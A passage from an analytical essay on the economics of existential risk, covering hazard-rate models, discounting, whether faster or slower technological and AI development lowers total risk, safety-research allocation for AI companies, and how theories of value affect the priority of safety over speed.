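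This criticism of the usual argument is fair, but stopping at 2% needs a separate justification. On the lower-end figures that Greaves and Tarsney quote, the next hundred years contain about a hundred-millionth of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. The far-future benefits of further spending would fall below what the money could do for people this century only if that spending became almost useless, or as likely to increase risk as to reduce it. That could happen if useful projects ran out or too few people were able to do the work, but not through a gradual decline in effectiveness alone.

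### If risk falls ten-thousandfold

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.18% a year, which is equivalent to the first planner's one in six per century. At $10 million per life, removing one year's risk is worth about $18,000 to each person now alive. If the hazard rate falls to a ten-thousandth of that level, the value falls to $1.82.

The result is different if all future years count equally. Removing one year's risk then gains exactly one year of civilisation at any constant hazard, so the gain is the same before and after the fall in risk. If a person's forty remaining years are worth $10 million, one year is worth $250,000 per person. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a pure time preference of 1% a year.

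| Hazard rate per year | Present lives only | All future years, counted equally | All future years, discounted at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | $18,000 | $250,000 | $39,000 |
| 0.000018% | $1.82 | $250,000 | $5 |

These are the values per person of removing all of one year's risk, which no real measure could do. After the fall in risk, a measure that removed 1% of the year's risk would be worth about two cents per person counting only people now alive, and $2,500 per person if all future years counted equally. With even a modest pure time preference, the long-run value falls nearly as much as the value to people now alive as risk falls.

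The same fall would reduce the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's programme from $646 billion to about $65 million, if it still removed the same proportion of the risk. A government that counted only present lives should then cancel the programme, but one that weighted all future years equally might keep funding it if it could still find and remove some of the remaining risk.

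## Whether faster or slower development lowers the total risk

A society can change the hazard rate by spending on safety or by changing the pace of technological development. Whether it should speed up or slow down depends largely on whether it faces state risk, which accumulates over time, or transition risk, which occurs once, during a particular change. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had to check that it would not ignite the atmosphere. That was a transition risk, and it ended with the test. The nuclear arsenals built afterward have posed a state risk for about eighty years.

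Suppose a civilisation has two dangerous stages of technology ahead of it. The first lasts 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the second lasts 100 years at 0.1% a year, and after that the civilisation is safe. Each stage adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, so the chance of reaching safety is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Developing twice as fast halves the time spent in each stage, which lowers cumulative risk to 0.1 and raises the chance to 90%. At half speed the chance is 67%. If the civilisation stops developing permanently in the second stage, it has a 50% chance of surviving about another 690 years, but it cannot survive indefinitely.

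Now suppose that each stage carries a single risk of 9.5% on the day the civilisation enters it, and none afterwards. The chance of getting through both stages is again 82%, but it no longer depends on how fast the civilisation develops. The civilisation can avoid a stage's risk only by stopping before that stage.

### Time spent at each level of technology

The simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper contains only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, *A*, which covers everything a civilisation can do, including designing pathogens and making vaccines against them. Because technology only advances in this model, civilisation passes through each level exactly once. Cumulative risk can therefore be a sum over levels instead of years:

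*X* = Σ *h*(*A*) × *T*(*A*),

where *h*(*A*) is the hazard rate at level *A* and *T*(*A*) is the number of years civilisation spends there. An acceleration shortens *T*(*A*) at some levels and lengthens it at none, and it leaves *h*(*A*) alone. It therefore cannot raise the sum. If the sum is finite, acceleration lowers it. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference to that.

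Faster development shortens the time people spend at dangerous levels of risk, which they would have reached anyway. But people living through the acceleration might think it increases the total risk, because if technology is becoming more dangerous, moving faster makes the yearly risk climb sooner.

A temporary boost to technology, by contrast, raises total risk if the higher level it brings is more dangerous. Technology runs ahead for a few years and then returns to its old path, so civilisation reaches the higher level early but doesn't leave any level sooner.

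A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible when it would otherwise be impossible. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount each century, the hazard rate falls to a half, a third, then a quarter of its initial level, and so on, which the first section showed is too slow for survival to be possible. If technology instead grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls to a quarter, a ninth, then a sixteenth, and cumulative risk is finite.

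Stagnation has the opposite effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was probably lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

### Why wealth could make risk rise and then fall

Nothing in this first model suggests that higher technology will in fact be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a reason from a second model, even though they assume there that every advance makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. A planner can respond by giving up consumption, for instance by banning a risky way of producing something or by paying for pandemic detection. Let *A* now be the most that society could consume, and *z* the share of it that society does consume. The hazard rate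 is

*h* = *k* × *A*^α × *z*^β,

where *k* is a constant. A 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by about α%, and a 1% cut in consumption lowers it by about β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and put all of its growth into safety would become safer over time. They also assume that β is greater than 1, which gives safety efforts diminishing returns.

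At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor. They value extra consumption highly, and the future they could lose is worth less than it will be once everyone is richer. During this period, the hazard rate rises with technology. Growth makes extra consumption less important and survival more valuable, until giving up some consumption for safety becomes worthwhile. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, although actual consumption keeps rising. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard rate falls.

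The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, which Aschenbrenner first derived in a 2020 paper. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Economists have since found a similar pattern in some kinds of pollution, which rise as a country industrialises and fall once it can afford to clean up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate their model with η at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, and both growth and the discount rate at 2% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and they choose *k* so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, to nearly 0.18%, and then declines. In this simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would remove ten years of hazard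 from the total and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Learning that the economy will soon grow faster also raises it, because the planner then has more to lose and spends more on safety at once.

After the peak, however, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve. On these figures, the risk over the next hundred years is about 14%, and more of the remaining risk comes after that century than during it. The risk would take about 3,000 years to fall to one in a million per century, and by then potential consumption would have grown by a factor of about 10^26. MacAskill's argument that growth must slow down is a serious problem for this part of the model. The Kuznets curve makes it more believable that risk will fall, but with these numbers it gives little support to a short time of perils.

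There is some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. Most of this spending protects people alive today from ordinary dangers. Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about $100 million in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant effort, since it leaves out consumption that people forgo because of regulation, as well as work on smaller disasters that also makes the largest ones less likely.

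### The conditions for long-run survival

With steady exponential growth, civilisation in this model has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if η is greater than 1. At the planner's best choice, the benefit of slightly higher consumption has to equal the harm from the extra risk. This gives

*C*^(1 − η) = β × *h* × *V*,

where *C* is consumption and *V* is the expected value of civilisation's future. If η is greater than 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. *V* levels off while *C*^(1 − η) keeps shrinking, so *h* has to shrink too. If η is less than 1, *V* eventually grows as fast as *C*^(1 − η), and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. At η = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to one over time, which is just too slow for cumulative risk to stay finite. Economists' usual estimates of η lie between one and two, so the condition probably holds, though some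 of those estimates are close to the limit.

Growth also has to be fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, it has to grow faster than the fifth power of time under the illustrative figures. With slower growth, the willingness to pay for safety rises too slowly.

When η is below 1, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed, but acceleration can bring it much sooner. With η = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, and civilisation lasts another 200 years on average. If society had stopped developing technology in 1949, the hazard would have stayed at 0.024% a year, and civilisation's expected lifetime would have been about 4,200 years. So someone who thinks that permanent safety cannot be achieved may have good reason to favour slower development. The formula for cumulative risk does not show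 this difference, because the sum is infinite in both cases.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the *n*th power of the speed of development. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology, so cumulative risk is proportional to speed^(*n* − 1). State risk is the case *n* = 0. When *n* = 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly society develops it. Bostrom compares this to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, where drawing faster does not change the colour of the next ball. When *n* = 2, developing technologies at the same time makes each of them more dangerous, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one before the next arrives.

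The table gives the chance of getting through the whole period, if cumulative risk is 0.2 at the present speed.

| Speed of development | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the present speed | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Present speed | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Twice the present speed | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Most societies probably face both state risk and dangers that grow with the speed of development. Suppose that at the present speed state risk contributes 0.2 to cumulative risk, and a danger with *n* = 2 contributes another 0.05. At *m* times the present speed, the total is 0.2/*m* + 0.05*m*. This is lowest at twice the present speed, where it is 0.2 instead of 0.25. At four times the present speed it is 0.25 again, and at higher speeds the total is greater than at the present speed.

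In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that a general acceleration usually lowers risk, with exceptions for severe policy failures and for risks that speed itself creates. The December 2025 version centres on the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, which they find is "typically positive and may easily be high". They criticise earlier models for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. Faster development gives society both more consumption and more safety until growth reaches the risk-minimising rate, beyond which society has to trade one for the other.

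This claim is more careful than a general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, quotes the new version as saying that the safest growth rate may be finite but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The newsletter concludes that braking is always the wrong response to danger. That does not follow, because although a positive safest rate rules out stopping for ever, the present rate could still be above it.

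A planner's response can make acceleration safer even when *n* is greater than 1. With the same illustrative values, suppose that *n* = 2 and the planner is already giving up consumption for safety. If development briefly doubles in speed and policy stays the same, the risk at each level of technology doubles. If the planner instead follows the best policy, cutting consumption by a further 43% during the acceleration, the risk at each level falls by about a third. But a government seems very unlikely to make such a large cut because research has sped up.

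Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that their formula assumes that a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. This is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a pathogen from any laboratory, but wrong for protective equipment, because twice as many laboratories need twice as much of it. They therefore offer the result only as an illustration of how policy might change the effect of speed.

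### Uneven progress and poor policy

The argument for acceleration is also weaker if only some things speed up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology makes the world more dangerous, while a separate set of safety tools and policies improves with the square of time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite. If people speed it up so that it grows with time to the power 1.5, but safety improves no faster, cumulative risk becomes infinite and survival impossible.

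Some objections to faster growth are of this kind. In a forum discussion of the earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant raised Wei Dai's argument that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than an unsafe version and was receiving less effort, so slower growth would leave more time for safety. The participant also mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that extra people and computing power help the unsafe project more than the safe one. If Dai and Yudkowsky are right, economic growth speeds up dangerous work more than protective work, rather than moving civilisation evenly along one path.

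One option is to hold back only the dangerous technologies. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques were so closely connected that any attempt to separate them would fail within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation might be valuable if advanced AI is likely to transform society soon.

Poor policy could reverse the conclusion as well. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, if nobody ever gave up any consumption for safety, civilisation would have about a 70% chance of surviving the next century and a 6% chance of surviving the next two. Faster growth would then only bring the disaster forward. Real governments fall between this case and the ideal planner. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect measures that would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The model also has one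 planner for the whole world, while actual states compete and may each leave safety to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this limitation, but argue that slowing down reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of greater wealth.

Thorstad made a different criticism of Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, though he treated it as the best argument that we live in a time of perils. According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, he objected that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying real risks probably come from technology. A society could consume less without becoming any safer from an engineered pathogen. A forum post, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, partly defends the model on the grounds that designs do no damage until somebody builds something, so a civilisation could know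 how to make nuclear weapons and remain safe by never making any.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. Technology can now raise the hazard directly in the model, which answers his complaint about where risk comes from better than his complaint about what would remove it. The hazard still falls towards zero as society gives up more consumption, and Thorstad had reason to doubt that. If a few people could build a deadly pathogen cheaply and in secret, a rich society might spend half its income on safety without removing the danger. Even a very small hazard that no spending could reduce would make catastrophe certain in the long run.

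### Whether progress also brings the end forward

In a 2024 Forethought essay on advancing progress, Ord asks what would happen if all kinds of progress moved forward by a year and stayed a year ahead. The usual argument is that people would benefit because each later year would be better than it otherwise would have been. Ord shows that this depends on how humanity ends.

In his framework for humanity's longterm trajectory, introduced in the second section, a one-year advance replaces a year at the present level with a year at the final level if the date of humanity's end is fixed. The date might be fixed because an asteroid will hit the Earth whatever people do. But if humanity will end when it reaches some fatal technology, the advance also makes the end come a year earlier, so humanity only loses a year at the present level.

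Let *e* be the probability that the end moves forward with everything else. The expected gain from a one-year advance is then

(1 − *e*) × *v*(end) − *v*(now),

where *v*(now) and *v*(end) are the values of a year now and at the end. If a year at the end would be ten times as valuable as a year now, advancing progress is worthwhile unless *e* is above 90%.

Ord concludes that the case for advancing progress is undermined because we know so little about whether doing so would also bring forward humanity's end. The formula makes his conclusion look too strong, since a large enough improvement in later life can outweigh a considerable chance of losing a year. But the formula leaves out any change in the probability that humanity will reach a long future. As the second section showed, a one-in-a-million fall in that probability would cancel the whole gain, even for a future of only a million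 years. So the most important question is still whether moving faster makes survival more likely, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models address.

One defence of progress is that people should discount distant losses. A thread on the Progress Forum, *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, quotes Ord's answer that this would make progress good only because of "fundamental societal impatience", which he compares to stealing from the future to benefit the present. Ord recommends either learning more about how progress affects extinction or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. The second option would change the direction of development, which is useful even if nobody knows the best overall speed.

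### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy tries to quantify the choice between faster and slower science. In his preferred model, which counts long-run gains in income and health, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The main harm he considers is that science may soon allow many more people to engineer dangerous viruses, which would suddenly raise the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe.

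If science could not end civilisation, this jump in mortality would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits. The harms would equal the benefits if roughly an extra 0.15% of the population died each year, which is 12 million people in a population of eight billion. Clancy argues that the best available forecasts are well below this.

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated 59 questions about long-run risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term prediction, and the rest were specialists. After the debates, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance, and the median specialist a 10.25% chance, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. From the tournament's answers, Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecast is 20 times the superforecasters'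 for yearly mortality and 140 times for yearly extinction risk.

If faster science could lead to extinction, whether it is worth having depends on the value of the long-run future. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the specialists' forecasts should not want faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present social welfare. The superforecasters' extinction risk is 140 times lower, so by simple proportion their threshold is about 14,000 years, and perhaps more because they also expect fewer deaths from lesser disasters. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and thinks the case for faster science is good on their figures.

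A planner who counts the whole long-run stock would exceed either threshold, since that stock could support civilisation for millions or billions of years. For this planner, even the superforecasters' risk would be enough to oppose faster science, if faster science increased the total risk. Clancy's basic comparison, however, assumes that a pause avoids a year of danger. He also considers whether science could eventually reduce the danger, in which case it might be better to get through the dangerous period quickly.

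His opening example shows why the order of discoveries matters. A philanthropist pays for reforms that speed up academic science, and as a result terrorists can make bioweapons sooner. AI companies are developing systems that could provide a defence, but they don't depend on academic science, so the reforms don't bring the defence forward and the world is exposed for longer. If the reforms also sped up vaccines and detection, the period of exposure might not get longer.

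### Using a delay for safety research

A slowdown can lower transition risk if people use the extra time to make the next step safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a single AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger systems, and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI under a ceiling of about 1%. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the company.

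A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a system of a given ability exists, and part is added with each increase in ability. A pause stops the risk from increases in ability for as long as it lasts, but the monthly risk from existing systems continues. Safety research lowers both kinds of risk, and its findings continue to reduce the risk from later systems.

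Without such knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17.2 months. The company has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes. In practice it must be more productive than that, because the company also needs computing power to develop its systems.

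Gan proposes that the company first put everything into safety and then repeat the original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the company has four times as much after a year's delay, and can reach each milestone exactly a year late using an eighth of it instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. This plan is sure to meet both promises if safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the minimum that any plan would need. At that productivity, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, which is 13% of the five-year value. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind that loses the least value needs only 7.5 months of preparation and loses 4.1% of the five-year value.

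The company can also improve safety without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% while every advance still arrives on time. If the original risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends more on safety later, as society gets richer, whereas Gan's company should devote a larger share to safety early, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger and the danger ends with the 18-month period. As Gan notes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model only the speed of technology, while the company in Gan's model can also change its direction.

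The percentages rest on judgement, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The results also depend on lessons from present systems carrying over to much stronger ones. If these lessons lose value as systems change, Gan finds a larger gap between the productivity that any plan would need and the productivity at which this one is sure to work. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no division of computing power can keep both promises, and the regulator would have to accept either a higher monthly risk or a delay long enough for a rival to catch up.

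## Assumptions about value and prediction that the argument needs

A planner could accept every risk estimate in the earlier sections and still not put safety far ahead of speed, because the ranking also depends on how much an enormous stock of resources is worth, whose lives count, and whether anything people do this century will affect the distant future.

### Linear value

In his 2003 argument, Bostrom treats value as linear in resources, so twice as many stars are worth twice as much. One objection is that extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. Suppose instead that the value of a year grows with the natural logarithm of the resources people use in it. A stock 10^20 times larger then adds ln(10^20), or about 46 units, to each year's value, whereas linear value would multiply the total by 10^20. If people today live at 100 times the level at which life has no value,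 a year now is worth ln(100), or 4.6 units, so the larger stock would make each year only about eleven times as good.

Whether value is logarithmic or linear matters most for the choice between safety and consumption. On the logarithmic view, giving up half of one year's consumption reduces value by ln(2), or 0.69 units. If the future would last a million years at the higher level, the sacrifice is worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival by more than about one in 70 million. On the linear view, an increase of one in 10^26 would be more than enough. A society with logarithmic values should still pay for effective safety measures, but it would stop spending on them much sooner than a society with linear values.

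The choice between safety and speed hardly changes, and if anything the case for safety gets stronger. Losing one galaxy in five billion reduces the value of a future year by a percentage about one-fiftieth as large as on the linear view.

In the fifth section, a stock of resources was best spread over time if η = 1 (the logarithmic case) and best used as fast as possible if η = 0 (the linear case). It looks inconsistent to assume η = 1 when deciding how fast to use resources and η = 0 when valuing survival.

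The best reply is that η describes what one person gains from being richer, while a larger stock of resources can also support more people. If each star supports ten billion people at a given standard of living, doubling the number of stars doubles the number of lives, however little each person would gain from extra wealth. Value then grows in proportion to resources if adding a happy person is equally good no matter how many others exist. Bostrom argued that his conclusion holds if some significant part of what matters adds up across people in this way, even though other goods, such as diversity, might add less and less as the population grows. This is a good answer to the economic objection, but not to someone who doubts that creating more happy people is good at all.

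### A limit on value

Value might also be bounded, rising with total well-being but never passing a fixed limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily, freely and at peace on an unspoilt Earth. Hardly anyone would swap this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On the linear view, they should make the swap if the better future were more than a thousand times as good, which it easily could be with roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. On a bounded view, the common-sense utopia may already be close to the limit.

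A bound on value also protects a planner from fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a minuscule chance of a large enough one. In the fourth section, a one-in-a-thousand chance of very low later risk made cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% worth about 20 centuries like the present. If the whole future cannot be worth more than a thousand such centuries, that chance adds at most 0.02 of a century to the value of the cut, which is less than the cut would be worth even if risk never fell.

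Comparing risk with delay doesn't itself require tiny probabilities, since a one-in-six risk is not tiny. The argument involves tiny probabilities when a planner expects risk to stay high and relies on a small chance that it won't, or when a single donor's gift changes the probability of survival by a trillionth.

Bounded views have serious problems of their own. They make the value of saving humanity depend on how many people lived in the ancient world, or live on planets we will never see, because those lives count towards the limit on total value. If the universe already contains vast populations, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. Value as a smooth function of population is almost linear over such a small range, so a planner with a bounded view should behave much like one with a linear view.

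*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that badness has no such limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low upper bound and badness is unbounded, the worst possible use of 10^22 star systems would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. A probability of that outcome slightly above one in 10^22 would then make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who adopted the bound to avoid chasing tiny chances of enormous benefit would still have their decisions determined by tiny probabilities, in this case of enormous harm.

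### Counting only people who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so nobody loses anything when a happy person never comes into existence. In 2003, Bostrom considered a version that counts people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He placed this loss in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view existential risk is very important but does not outweigh every other concern.

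The answer is different if some living people might survive that long. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount, unless extra resources soon stop improving a person's life (Bill Gates, he noted, does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money). Speed then matters as well as safety, because anyone who dies of old age during a delay would miss the benefit.

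Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for AI systems far more capable than people. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without such a system, and would have 1,400 if it cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

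which holds for any risk below 97%. If the system would add only 20 years to each life, the limit is 33%.

Waiting may make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. If existing people have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, about 2.5% of them die each year. A planner who counts only existing people therefore loses about 2.5% of the value at stake with each year of delay, which is about 125 million times the two parts in ten billion lost when all future lives count. The break-even delay for one percentage point of safety falls from 50 million years to about five months. In the second section's research example, where the risk starts at 10% and falls by 2% of its current level each year, this planner should not wait at all, while one who counts all future lives should wait about 800 years. If the risk starts at 50% and each year's work removes a tenth of what remains,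 the planner who counts only existing people should wait a little over nine years and launch with the risk still at 19%.

In Bostrom's model, valuing later years less usually makes the best wait before launch longer, since most of the benefit lies centuries away, but it can make the wait shorter if life afterwards would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are less likely to survive a delay. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers.

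Critics objected mainly to the choice of whom the calculation counts. In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that many living people care about future generations, a preference the calculation ignores. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown the recommendations as merely the result of one moral view.

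In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out for length. He told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist.

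The objection about preferences is strong because it applies even if only existing people count. If someone values 1,400 more years of life only twice as much as 40 more years, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 50%. If they also value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years, it falls to a third. That threshold is still high, but it depends heavily on preferences that nobody has measured well.

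A planner who counts only existing people should save resources for later only to the extent that those people will live to use them. Spending on safety then falls to what ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify.

### A small pure time preference

A planner could count everyone who will ever live but give people less weight the later they live. As the first section showed, discounting at 1% a year reduces the value of a benefit a thousand years away to almost nothing.

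Much lower rates of pure time preference also remove most of the value of long-run resources, because no spacecraft can travel faster than light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so nobody can use its resources for at least 2.5 million years. At a pure time preference of ρ per year, those resources count for at most e^(−2,500,000ρ) of their full value. If ρ is one in a million, this limit is 8%, and for a galaxy 100 million light years away it is about 4 × 10^(−44). At that rate, hardly any of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach would matter, apart from our own and its nearest neighbours.

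Pure time preference also makes delay worse. If nearly all of the value comes after the delay, each year of waiting reduces that value by a share ρ, in addition to the loss of galaxies.

| Pure time preference per year | Total weight of all future years, in present years | Greatest weight of Andromeda's resources | Break-even delay for one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 99.8% | 8 million years |
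| One in a million | 1 million | 8% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10^(−1,086) | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 | 10^(−10,857) | 1 year |

The break-even delay is longer if life during the wait is nearly as good as life afterwards, and this is likely to matter at the higher discount rates. Even so, Bostrom's claim that his conclusion survives some discounting is true only for very low rates. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year of delay can lose more value than a year of existential risk at one in six per century.

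Pure time preference also changes the choice between using and saving. With η = 1, the planner should use a share *h* + ρ of a fixed stock each year. If the hazard rate *h* has fallen to one in a million a year, a pure time preference ρ of 1% raises that share about ten thousandfold, and the share then barely depends on how safe the world has become.

Philosophers have mostly rejected pure time preference, arguing that a person's suffering is no less bad because it happens later. A more sympathetic defence appeals to partiality. People may give extra weight to their own children, and Mogensen has considered whether a generation may similarly favour its nearer successors. But it is hard to see why such partiality should shrink by a constant percentage each year, so that someone living 100,000 years from now counts for almost nothing compared with someone living 99,000 years from now.

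Moral objections to caring about the distant future tend to have awkward implications for other moral questions. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson examines what it takes to reject longtermism even if people today had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. Rejecting it in that case creates severe theoretical problems, which Wilkinson suspects are worse than those of accepting longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts about what present action can achieve.

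### Futures between success and failure

The break-even calculations treat the future as either a success worth *V* or a failure worth nothing. Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule works only if nearly all likely futures are either close to the best possible or nearly worthless.

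Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′, its total gain is

(*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*).

An action can raise the expected value of the future by improving the chance of survival or by improving the future for those who survive. Only the first gain counts under maxipok. Suppose a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If *K* is the value of the future when humanity survives without that government, the expected value is 99% of *K* without the government and 95% with it. Someone following maxipok would choose the government, even though its expected value is lower.

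One defence of the rule is that any civilisation that avoids disaster will eventually discover what is right and do it. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. A subtler version is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those who care only a little about doing good would eventually spend most of their resources on it. They could still be wrong about what is good, or keep accumulating star systems just for the sake of having them.

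Another defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future without it is nearly worthless. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Even if the defence is right, different groups might divide up the galaxies. If a tenth of the resources went to the best use and the rest to something nearly worthless, the future would have about a tenth of its possible value.

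If intermediate futures are likely, improving *K*, the value of the future if we survive, can do as much good as reducing risk. At a one-in-six risk, *P* is 5/6, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as making the surviving future 1.2% better. Once risk has fallen to one in ten million per century, removing all of a century's risk gains at most a ten-millionth of *K*, so any lasting improvement larger than that would do more good. A planner who expects a short time of perils should therefore expect the best long-run work to shift from preventing catastrophe to improving the surviving future.

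That shift may come too late. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it at least as likely as extinction that this century will lock in some values, institutions or division of power. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. Star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. If lock-in could come this century, part of an early safety budget should go towards influencing who holds power when it happens, what rights digital minds will have, and how nations divide up space. Lock-in also affects the choice between safety and speed, since a delay could give people time to think before they make irreversible decisions.

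The objection to all-or-nothing futures is convincing, but it barely changes the comparison with delay, because a year's delay still loses about two parts in ten billion whether the rest of the effort goes into *P* or *K*. The objection does change what a safety budget should be spent on. Estimates of how much a given effort could improve a lock-in are mostly guesses, and people are more likely to disagree about which institutions are good than about whether extinction is bad.

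### Effects that later events undo

Locked-in institutions would last by definition, but most effects of present action may fade. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls one version of this worry "Weak Attractors". People might make it more likely that the world is in some good condition a hundred years from now, yet barely affect whether it is in that condition a million years later. After all, economic and political forecasts often become unreliable within a decade.

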